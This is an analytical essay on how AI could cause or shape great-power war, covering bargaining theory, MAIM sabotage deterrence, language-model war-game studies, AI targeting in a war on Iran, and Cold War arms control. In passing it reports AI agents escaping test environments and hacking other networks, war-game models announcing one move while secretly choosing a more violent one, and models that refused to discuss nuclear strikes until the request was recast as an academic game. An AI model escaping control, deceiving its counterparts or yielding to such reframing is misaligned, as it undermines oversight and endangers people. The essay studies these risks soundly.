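Fearon also describes how nuclear weapons change a contest between great powers from something like a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, into something more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can then prevail even if it is weaker. This makes conquest less likely, but leaders can still accept too much risk of nuclear war.

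This argument is persuasive about deliberate conquest but less reassuring about a crisis. AI could frighten a government that relies on its missiles even if it couldn't destroy all of them. If AI made submarines easier to find, their owner might build more weapons or change how it controls its arsenal, which Fearon accepts could be dangerous. He considers a planned first strike unlikely and worries more that each side will fear the other's attack once a crisis has begun. Brundage likewise warns that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it thinks a rival is about to neutralise its deterrent.

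### Speed, cheaper wars and AI acting on its own

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a "flash war", in which automated defences react to each other faster than people can intervene. It compares this to the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading programs amplified an ordinary market movement and about a trillion dollars of share value vanished within minutes. Unlike the crash, from which the market soon recovered, a flash war would cause deaths that could not be reversed. In 2014 a leak revealed that America's National Security Agency was developing MonsterMind, a system to detect and block cyberattacks automatically. Some suggested that it might one day retaliate without human approval.

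Human delay has prevented at least one possible disaster. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm. The system had mistaken sunlight on cloud tops for missiles, according to the World Economic Forum (2018). A computer with the authority to retaliate might have started a nuclear war.

Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. But people decided whether to fight in those historical cases, so this history provides little evidence about states that let machines decide. It supports keeping people in charge more than it supports expecting automation to be safe. AI could also influence a war by advising leaders who still make the final decision, and researchers have tested this possibility in simulated crises.

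Another worry is that AI will reduce the losses an aggressor suffers in war. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* argues that autonomous weapons would remove a major barrier to war, because leaders would no longer have to explain the deaths of their own soldiers. Bargaining theory supports this up to a point. If robots cut the cost of fighting in Fearon's example from $20 to $5 for each side, the range of splits that both sides prefer to war shrinks from between $30 and $70 to between $45 and $55.

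The evidence on public opinion is less clear. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2023), a doctoral dissertation, found that robotic weapons had no significant effect on Russians' support for a hypothetical military intervention, and that moral arguments had the most influence. It tested only one scenario, and Russia's leaders may not need much public support. In a war between nuclear powers, though, soldiers' deaths would be a small part of the possible harm, so using robots would do little to make such a war seem more acceptable.

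Fearon expects better sensors and targeting to help defenders more than attackers, because troops must expose themselves when they advance. Hacking may also discourage aggression, because a general who can't be sure whether the enemy has penetrated the army's computers has less confidence in any complicated plan. But this restraint would disappear if one side could find every intruder in its own systems and disable the enemy's.

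AI might also start a war without anyone's permission. Mueller sets aside the possibility of AI seizing large military forces and fighting independently, because he thinks this is unlikely in the near term and avoidable. AI agents have since escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' computers, though this is still very far from commanding an army. A more immediate danger is that an escaped agent could break into the networks of another country, whose government could mistake this for a deliberate attack. Even a truthful denial from the agent's own government might not be believed, because a guilty government would also deny responsibility.

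### When fear of AI would restrain both sides

Hendrycks's wartime example can show when a shared danger would lead enemies to hold back. In the example, giving AI weapons more autonomy carries a 10% risk of losing control of them, and if only one side refuses to do this, it is certain to lose. The remaining assumptions are illustrative and not from Hendrycks. Victory is worth 1 and defeat 0, but if either side loses control, both get −L. Each side's risk is independent of the other's, and evenly matched sides each win half the time.

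| One side's choice | If the enemy refrains | If the enemy delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 0.5 | −0.1L |
| Delegate to AI | 0.9 − 0.1L | 0.405 − 0.19L |

The last entry combines an 81% chance that neither side loses control, in which case each has a 50% chance of winning, with a 19% chance that at least one side loses control.

If L is below 4, each side does better by delegating, whatever the enemy does. Both sides therefore delegate, although both would be better off if neither did. With L at 3, each side's expected payoff is −0.165, which is worse than an ordinary defeat. Promising not to delegate doesn't help, because each side gains by breaking the promise.

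If L is above 4.5, each side should not delegate, even if the enemy does. If L is between 4 and 4.5, each side does best by copying the other, so each needs only enough trust to expect the other not to delegate. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* uses a 99% chance of defeat instead of certain defeat, which lowers the thresholds slightly, to about 3.9 and 4.4.

Most people would probably put L far above 4.5 if losing control meant human extinction. But a leader who expects defeat to end the nation may not, because L is measured relative to the difference between victory and defeat. The perceived risk matters just as much. If leaders think the chance of losing control is 1% instead of 10%, the thresholds rise to about 49 and 49.5.

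Both sides must also take the danger seriously, because convincing only one government of the existential risk could leave it defeated and everyone still in danger. Suppose L is 10 for one government and 1 for its enemy. The enemy will delegate whatever the other government does, and the more worried government will refrain. It will then lose the war and still face a 10% risk that the enemy's AI escapes control.

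Other game models suggest that a common danger can encourage cooperation. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding existential and systemic risks to a model of the AGI race could create conditions for cooperation to prevent the technology from spreading. The Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* reports a similar argument by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, who think a race to superintelligence is self-defeating because it makes great-power conflict and loss of control more likely. Their argument has the same weakness as the game, which is that a race is self-defeating only for governments that believe the danger is real and think their rivals believe it too.

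### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang suggest that states could restrain one another without such shared beliefs, by threatening to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world with AI. They call this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

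"Superintelligence Strategy", a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state that builds superintelligence may lose control of it, which would endanger everyone. If the state keeps control, it may be able to dominate every other state. Its rivals have reason to prevent both outcomes, so they would interfere with the project, perhaps by secretly corrupting the training of its models or, if that failed, by attacking its data centres. A government that expects this has little to gain from trying to build superintelligence. The paper argues that the world is already approaching this situation. To make it more stable, it recommends that states explain in advance how they would escalate and put data centres far from cities.

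MAIM has an important advantage over an agreement based on trust, because a state can threaten sabotage even if it expects its rival to cheat. But under nuclear deterrence, a country can retaliate after missiles have landed, whereas sabotage has to happen before the rival succeeds. The state therefore needs to know how close its rival is, which is hard to observe in AI development.

The risk of a mistake could easily add up over time. If two states each had an independent 5% chance per year of mistaking ordinary research for an attempt at domination, the chance of at least one such mistake over ten years would be about 64%. Not every mistake would lead to sabotage, or every act of sabotage to war, but a system that relies on early attacks needs very good intelligence about rivals.

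Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubts that the nuclear comparison holds. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies to critics of MAIM that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals and that cyber commands routinely prepare attacks on rivals' technology. This is a good answer to doubts that states would prepare for sabotage, but a less convincing one to doubts that they could recognise the right moment to act, or that sabotage would stop a project from restarting with hidden copies of its models.

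Another criticism is about whether one state has the right to threaten another with sabotage. According to AI Frontiers, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) calls such threats "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers replies that they are self-defence, since other states can regard an attempt at domination as an act of war. Even if the threats are justified, peace depends on how the target responds, and the target is unlikely to see them as self-defence, particularly if it believes its research is peaceful.

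Retaliation in kind might not prevent sabotage either. Mueller's chapter argues that a state losing the AI race may gladly accept damage to its own AI in exchange for damaging the leader's more valuable AI. This makes the threat of sabotage more believable, which supports MAIM, but it also gives the weaker state a reason to attack a rival that has no plan to dominate anyone. To deter this, the leader would need to threaten something worse than damage to the weaker state's AI, and the dispute could spread.

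The size of the American AI industry creates another problem. Mueller thinks that crippling it with physical attacks would take more than a few small strikes, and attacks on that scale could provoke a nuclear response. Smaller attacks would be safer but might not stop the research. The United States could make its data centres easier to attack to reassure China, but the companies that own them would probably object. MAIM therefore works best if sabotage can stop a project without seeming like the start of a war, and it is not obvious that any form of sabotage can.

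Some analysts would rather make attacks less tempting. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to focus on avoiding disaster whatever the outcome of the AI race, by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an enemy's AI weapons. Resilience gives rivals less reason to attack and doesn't threaten them much, but it also makes sabotage harder, so a fully resilient country could ignore the threat of sabotage that MAIM relies on.

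### Whether hostility is the greater danger

In 2025, RAND researchers Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak examined six ways AI might cause a war. As RAND summarises them, AI could encourage aggression by strengthening one state, or provoke a preventive attack by a state that feared falling behind. It could make fighting cheaper, or cause upheaval at home that leaders tried to distract from with conflict abroad. It could also take military action by accident or give leaders bad advice. The researchers conclude that none of this is likely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises, and because nuclear deterrence, human oversight and institutions restrain them.

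The conclusion seems reasonable for each route separately. But if each of the six had an independent 2% chance of causing a major war in a given decade, the combined chance would be about 11%, which is high for an event that could kill hundreds of millions of people. The routes could also reinforce each other, for example if a state that feared falling behind gave its AI more control over its weapons. And some of the restraints may weaken as AI improves, because armies give up human oversight when they automate decisions to save time.

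A more radical objection is that hostility between the United States and China is more dangerous than AI itself. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* states part of this view in its title. The Cuban missile crisis involved no advanced AI, yet President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". The United States and China could also fight over Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI. Mueller adds that many people who predict extraordinary technological change assume that the two countries will remain as hostile as they are today, although both will have new leaders.

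Whether hostility is the greater danger depends partly on how one weighs likelihood against severity. A nuclear war may be more likely than extinction caused by AI, but some people would probably survive it. Friendlier relations would also not remove the danger of AI escaping control, which could happen in a world at peace. Still, hostility contributes to nearly every route to war in this section. Britain does not plan to bomb American data centres, even though American companies are far ahead of British ones, because it does not expect the United States to use AI to conquer it.

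If hostility is the main problem, governments have a reason to prevent major war even if they reject everything Hendrycks says about evolution. They might also put an understanding over Taiwan ahead of a treaty limiting AI, because it could do more to prevent a war.

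## AI in simulated crises and in real wars

Armed forces rehearse crises with war games, in which people play the leaders of rival states. Researchers now give those roles to language models, partly to learn what advice such models might offer in a real crisis. Armies have also begun using AI to select targets, so evidence about AI in war comes from battlefields as well as games.

### The first war games

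In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues let five language models govern invented nations. All five escalated, often suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict. Some got into arms races, and in rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso et al., 2024) compared how national-security experts, and language models simulating those experts, played a two-move game about a crisis between the United States and China. The models agreed with the experts on about half of the 21 possible actions. On the rest they differed systematically, and they could be more aggressive. Their aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers asked them to write out a discussion among the players or just to state a team's moves. In these discussions the simulated players hardly responded to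 each other, and giving them different backgrounds did not make them behave as people with those backgrounds did.

### Payne's nuclear crises

The most alarming results came in February 2026 from Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear superpowers, loosely based on those of the early Cold War. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, each model went through three steps:

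1. It assessed the situation and its opponent.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced a move publicly and chose a move privately, and the two could differ.

Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from about 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate the confusion of war, the simulation sometimes replaced a move with a more violent one, and the opponent could not tell that the escalation was accidental.

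In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The only exception was a 40-turn game between two copies of GPT-5.2. In 76% of the games, at least one side threatened a strategic attack on the enemy's homeland. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

| Share of games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
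| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times it had chosen something less extreme, which an accident then escalated.

Eight of the options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one. When one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other reduced its violence only about a quarter of the time. Claude's minor moves usually matched what it had announced, but most of its stronger moves went further.

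Deadlines seemed to strongly affect how models played. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and lost to every other model, but when there was a deadline it used them in every game and won 75% of those against other models. Payne concludes that a model that looks safely restrained in one setting can be dangerously aggressive in another. However, the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

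### What the games reward

The rules of Payne's simulation are a more serious problem than its small sample. A true rate of nuclear use much below 76% would be unlikely to produce nuclear use in 20 of 21 games. But under the rules, the side that took the more violent action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so a player who made concessions lost ground unless the opponent conceded even more. Some scenarios also included a warning that a player's opportunity might not come again, and the instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and willing to take high risks. Payne had each model play both leaders and found that the differences between models persisted. That is good evidence that the models differ, but the rules could still explain why nearly all the games turned nuclear.

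War-game designers League and Dawson (2026) got a very different result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* They simulated a crisis between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute and let the models set their own aims. The states carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They also avoided war when one side had new tactical nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons.

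This suggests that the aggression came more from the objective than from the models. League and Dawson don't claim to have settled the question, because they ran each version only a few times and their players could also write their own moves rather than choose from a menu. The finding isn't very reassuring either, since an army would almost certainly give its planning software an objective, and "resolve the dispute on our terms" fairly describes what governments want in a crisis.

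In the largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models single questions instead of running games. They gave eight models from American and Chinese developers 151 scenarios written by experts, with variations, and asked every question five times. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers. They recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

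GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. It used nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games but recommended their use in under 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. Part of this gap arises because the first figure counts whole games and the second counts single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 choices per game. If every choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it at least once. A model that rarely recommends nuclear use in any single answer could therefore still recommend it at some point in many crises, if leaders keep asking for advice until the crisis ends.

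The answers also changed for reasons that shouldn't matter. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear threats or use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. That difference may partly reflect the two countries' real policies, but the effect of language is harder to defend. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models played a game in which only one side had nuclear weapons. Some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Several models had refused to discuss a nuclear strike when asked directly, but all nine cooperated once the researchers called it an academic game.

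Hints about how to behave also affect how much models escalate. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland with eight models, and all eight escalated more when primed with the idea of coercion.

### Advising and deciding

A language model has nothing at stake in a game, and newer versions have replaced the models that Payne tested. Nobody is proposing to let such models launch missiles. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of nuclear use. *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), published by Scale AI, which helped build the benchmark, also opposes letting AI make nuclear decisions.

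Researchers who think the results still matter reply that advice can be dangerous by itself. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI systems could contribute to a nuclear war by amplifying people's blind spots, speeding up escalation and overloading leaders with information. Jensen and colleagues worry that software that readily suggests nuclear threats could make such threats seem normal. A president might reject every recommendation to use nuclear weapons but still follow one to threaten their use, and the other side could respond with its own threat.

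Matlin (2026) sensibly argues in *Position* that governments should not base plans or policy on these games without an auditable argument that doing so is safe, because in an open-ended game a language model may decide both what a player attempts and whether it works. Matlin does see the games as useful stress tests of models that might influence real decisions. The existing results are nearly useless for forecasting how often AI would recommend nuclear war, but they are more informative as stress tests. Ordinary instructions were enough to make widely used models recommend nuclear strikes, and the models' restraint often depended on wording that a user might change without thinking about it.

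It is less clear whether people would do better. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with the models' answers, and experts also disagree about nuclear crises. But human leaders have got through every crisis since 1945 without using nuclear weapons, and Payne's models did not come close to matching that record. Payne suggests that fear, which models don't feel, may partly explain the record, and that luck may have helped too.

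### Targeting in the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 within a month. The American military relied on the software company Palantir's Maven Smart System. Only two years earlier, according to Airwars, the United States had publicly credited AI with helping to identify the targets of particular strikes, after raids on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria.

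Besides recognising objects in photographs, Maven combined radar, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It also identified which American unit was best placed to hit a target, and proposed the direction of attack and the munitions. Anthropic's language model Claude was reportedly part of the system and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder.

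This speed did not bring victory. By late November, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and effectively blockading the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". A government can use AI to find targets quickly and still not know whether destroying them will make the enemy give in.

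### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported the deaths of 168 children and 14 adults.

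By mid-March, a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The military apparently believed it was attacking a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to sources in a report carried by Egypt Independent. The school stood beside or within a larger Guard compound, but satellite images described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) show new separate entrances by early 2016 and a play area by 2017. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an American analyst noticed changes at the site years before the strike. The attack's planners missed the analyst's note, partly because their computer systems were not connected.

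AI's role in the mistake is disputed. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people. Bloomberg reported in September that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review told Bloomberg that outdated intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed. Erfan (2026) recounts this under the title *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, which overstates the finding by naming only AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a human made the final decision.

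These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Maven could have recommended the school because someone had given it an old list of bases, and a person could then have approved the strike without checking. In that case, the software would have worked as designed and a human would have made the decision, but reliance on AI would still have contributed to the deaths. Better software might have prevented them by matching the analyst's note with the list of targets. The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its findings, which reached the regional command in April. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported on calls to release them, but the Pentagon had still not published them by 26 November.

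A shortage of time is not a convincing excuse for failing to check targets properly. If an analyst needs four hours to check a target, 500 analysts could check 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift. The American military could surely arrange that before a war it chose to begin. But at this pace, even a low error rate means many mistaken strikes. If 1% of the 13,000 targets were mistakes, American and Israeli forces struck 130 wrong places in a month.

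### Why Ukraine keeps people in the loop

Hendrycks's theory predicts that an army facing defeat will hand more decisions to machines. Ukraine is fighting for its survival, yet its drone makers have been cautious. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), every Ukrainian company interviewed said that it leaves the final decision to strike to a person. One developer said that automatic targeting misses more than half of targets because they are camouflaged.

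Pentagon data from 2024 support the same conclusion. According to Air Force Times, they show that Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are old, and higher accuracy would not have prevented the attack on the school in Minab, because the military hit the building it intended to hit.

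The companies have an interest in sounding responsible, and their statements don't prove what soldiers do. Still, Ukraine is evidence that war doesn't necessarily remove human control, at least while people are better than machines at the task. The companies' reasons for keeping people in control are largely practical, so their caution may not last once automatic targeting improves.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

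A dispute in the United States shows more directly how military demand can put pressure on AI developers. Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which shut it out of military contracts.

On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for it, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A court in California had already ruled against a parallel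 label, calling it unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

If the label stands, it will have much the effect Hendrycks fears. A very wealthy customer is excluding a developer that sets limits, and other developers can take its place. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has said in court that it used Grok, the AI made by Elon Musk's company, to enable strikes on Iran. Officials choose which systems to buy, so this is controlled breeding, but they are selecting for fewer restrictions. How strongly this affects AI in general depends on how much developers earn from the military and its contractors.

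According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority of the court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. An army has good reason to want weapons that a supplier can't switch off during a battle. But the court's reasoning is awkward for anyone worried about loss of control, because a developer that can still correct or restrict its models is also one of the safeguards against AI that acts against human interests.

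Anthropic's limits were also fairly narrow. Claude reportedly helped select targets in Iran. If a person approved the strike on the school, as Petraeus believes, the strike broke neither limit.

### Starting a war or only fighting it

The evidence from Iran and Ukraine is almost entirely about how armies fight. There is no sign that AI advised American and Israeli leaders to attack Iran. The simulated games mostly concern escalation, because most begin with a crisis or dispute already under way. But Rivera and colleagues included a neutral scenario that began without any conflict, and the models escalated there too.

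There is much less evidence about how wars start. *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China* (Walker, 2026) describes a report that the two countries almost went to war over an analysis that a person wrote based on an AI model's false claims. If the report is accurate, this is the closest AI is known to have come to causing a major war, and it required neither autonomous weapons nor superintelligence. But "nearly" can mean anything from an argument in an office to ships preparing to fire, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on this case until more details are public.

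Feldstein's criticism suggests that leaders may overestimate how much faster targeting improves their chances of winning. If they do, they will demand more than a rival will accept, and Fearon's bargaining range shrinks. O'Connor writes that the Trump administration put unprecedented faith in automated systems when it attacked Iran. It is unknown whether the administration would have attacked without them.

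The way armies fight could also turn a limited war into a nuclear one. Unlike Iran, China and Russia could answer a mistaken strike with nuclear weapons. If one strike in 1,000 accidentally hit something that the enemy considered part of its nuclear forces, such as a radar or a command post, a campaign on the scale of the first month in Iran would include about 13 such strikes. After each one, the enemy's leaders would have to decide whether an attack on their nuclear weapons had begun.

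## Historical cases of rivals facing a shared danger

The United States and the Soviet Union lived with the danger of such misunderstandings for about forty years. The agreements they made and failed to make are the best available test of premise 4, that a danger to all gives rivals a reason to cooperate. In 1946 many leaders and much of the public believed that atomic weapons could destroy civilisation, but the two governments could not agree on what to do about them.

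### The plans of 1946

Scientists foresaw a nuclear arms race before anyone had tested an atomic bomb. As Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the American bomb project and negotiate joint control. That September, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who helped run American wartime science, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. The idea of international control spread quickly after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and in December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

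The American government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, to draw up a proposal. The committee turned to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a large public electricity authority. One of them, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, supplied the central idea.

The consultants first tried to design a system of inspection. According to Atomic Archive's text of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they concluded that inspection could not be the main safeguard while countries ran their own atomic industries. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have had to judge its owners' intentions. The consultants also feared that competition for uranium, which is plentiful in only a few places, would itself create dangerous tension.

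The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb, while countries used safer materials for research and electricity under licence. This would make inspection much easier, because any government that refined uranium on its own would plainly be breaking the rules, whatever its reasons. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would have a warning and plants of their own. The plan relied partly on "denaturing" fuel so that nobody could turn it into bombs, which is not technically possible.

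The consultants left most of the timetable to diplomats. But their chapter on the transition (reproduced by Atomic Archive) reassured American readers that the United States would be "in a favorable position" if the plan broke down halfway, because its plants would still be on American soil. Soviet readers could also conclude that a breakdown would leave the United States with the advantage.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan, largely because Congress found him acceptable. Baruch kept most of it but left more of the mining and refining to private companies and added penalties. In the speech published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which no great power could veto in the UN Security Council. He estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants could build a bomb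 within 12 months, which left little time for debate. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only after the control system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then consider how to enforce the ban. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

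### Why the talks failed

Baruch's and Gromyko's proposals each left the other side exposed. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, argued that the Soviet Union's only leverage was American ignorance of its scientific progress and its uranium. Baruch wanted a survey of raw materials at the start, so the Soviet Union would have had to reveal both while the United States kept its bombs and could still withdraw. Under Gromyko's proposal, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check that the Soviet Union wasn't building some.

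Inspection raised a similar difficulty, because any scheme must reveal enough to reassure one side without endangering the other. Inspectors who could find a secret Soviet bomb factory could also have revealed its location to American bomber crews. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a scheme that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the survival of the Soviet state.

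According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin made a public concession in November 1946. He approved a call for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system after his foreign minister reported that Soviet silence on inspection was leaving the country open to American criticism. The concession was probably tactical, since a few weeks earlier a Soviet diplomat had privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its policies "without any interference or control from the outside" (Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*).

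Baruch fought hardest over the veto, although it was probably the least important issue. As Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out, if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it regardless of how the Security Council voted. But Baruch had told Americans so often about the veto's crucial importance that he had little room to compromise.

On 31 December 1946 the UN commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still block them in the Security Council, and by early 1947 the plan was effectively dead. The number of nuclear bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

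Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he does not seem to have feared an arms race. American leaders had sent most of their troops home and wanted the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of western Europe. They also expected to keep their lead for years. One war plan assumed that the American monopoly would probably last until 1956, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

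The American and Soviet governments shared a danger, but each was more worried about the other, which counts against premise 4. Truman's advisers saw the bomb as protection against the Soviet army, and Stalin wanted one as protection against American bombs. A government that regards AI as its best defence against a rival may reason the same way, even if it accepts that AI could kill everyone.

Zaidi and Dafoe also find some encouragement for people who want to control AI. International control of the bomb, which would have seemed absurd in 1944, became official American policy within two years. Its supporters included pragmatists such as Secretary of State James Byrnes, who came to favor cooperation after finding that the bomb gave him no leverage over Soviet diplomats. But much of this support disappeared once it required sacrifices. Baruch and his team gave up on international control when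 they couldn't have it on their own terms.

### The agreements that followed

The superpowers had more success with narrower agreements. By August 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, they had set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and signed a treaty with Britain banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

Fear evidently helped, but the United States and the Soviet Union had been negotiating about nuclear tests since 1958, and disagreement over inspections had held them up. Underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes at a distance, so the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union offered two or three. They solved the problem by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. The ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the superpowers carried out more tests after signing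 it than before.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them for the time being, and promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire any and to accept international inspection, in return for help with peaceful nuclear energy. President Kennedy had feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, count nine today. The superpowers could cooperate on this treaty because neither wanted more nuclear powers, even among its own allies, and because most of the inspections would take place in other countries.

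In 1972, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union produced a freeze on missile launchers and a treaty limiting defences against missiles. Each side could count the other's launchers by satellite, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, cites SALT as proof that bitter rivals can cooperate on matters of existential importance. SALT does show this, but the freeze did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, and both sides went on to add thousands.

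Deep cuts came later. A 1987 treaty abolished a whole class of missiles and let inspectors visit each side's bases, and a 1991 treaty reduced long-range weapons. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to around 12,000. Most of this happened after Mikhail Gorbachev had begun to end the Cold War, when war was becoming less likely. This suggests that fear alone was not enough, since it would have produced the biggest cuts when war seemed closest. Schwartz and Horowitz report that arms control agreements built up over decades have since collapsed.

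### The biological weapons treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The United States gave up very little by joining, because President Nixon had already renounced such weapons in 1969. His advisers thought biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and might appeal to poorer countries that could not afford one.

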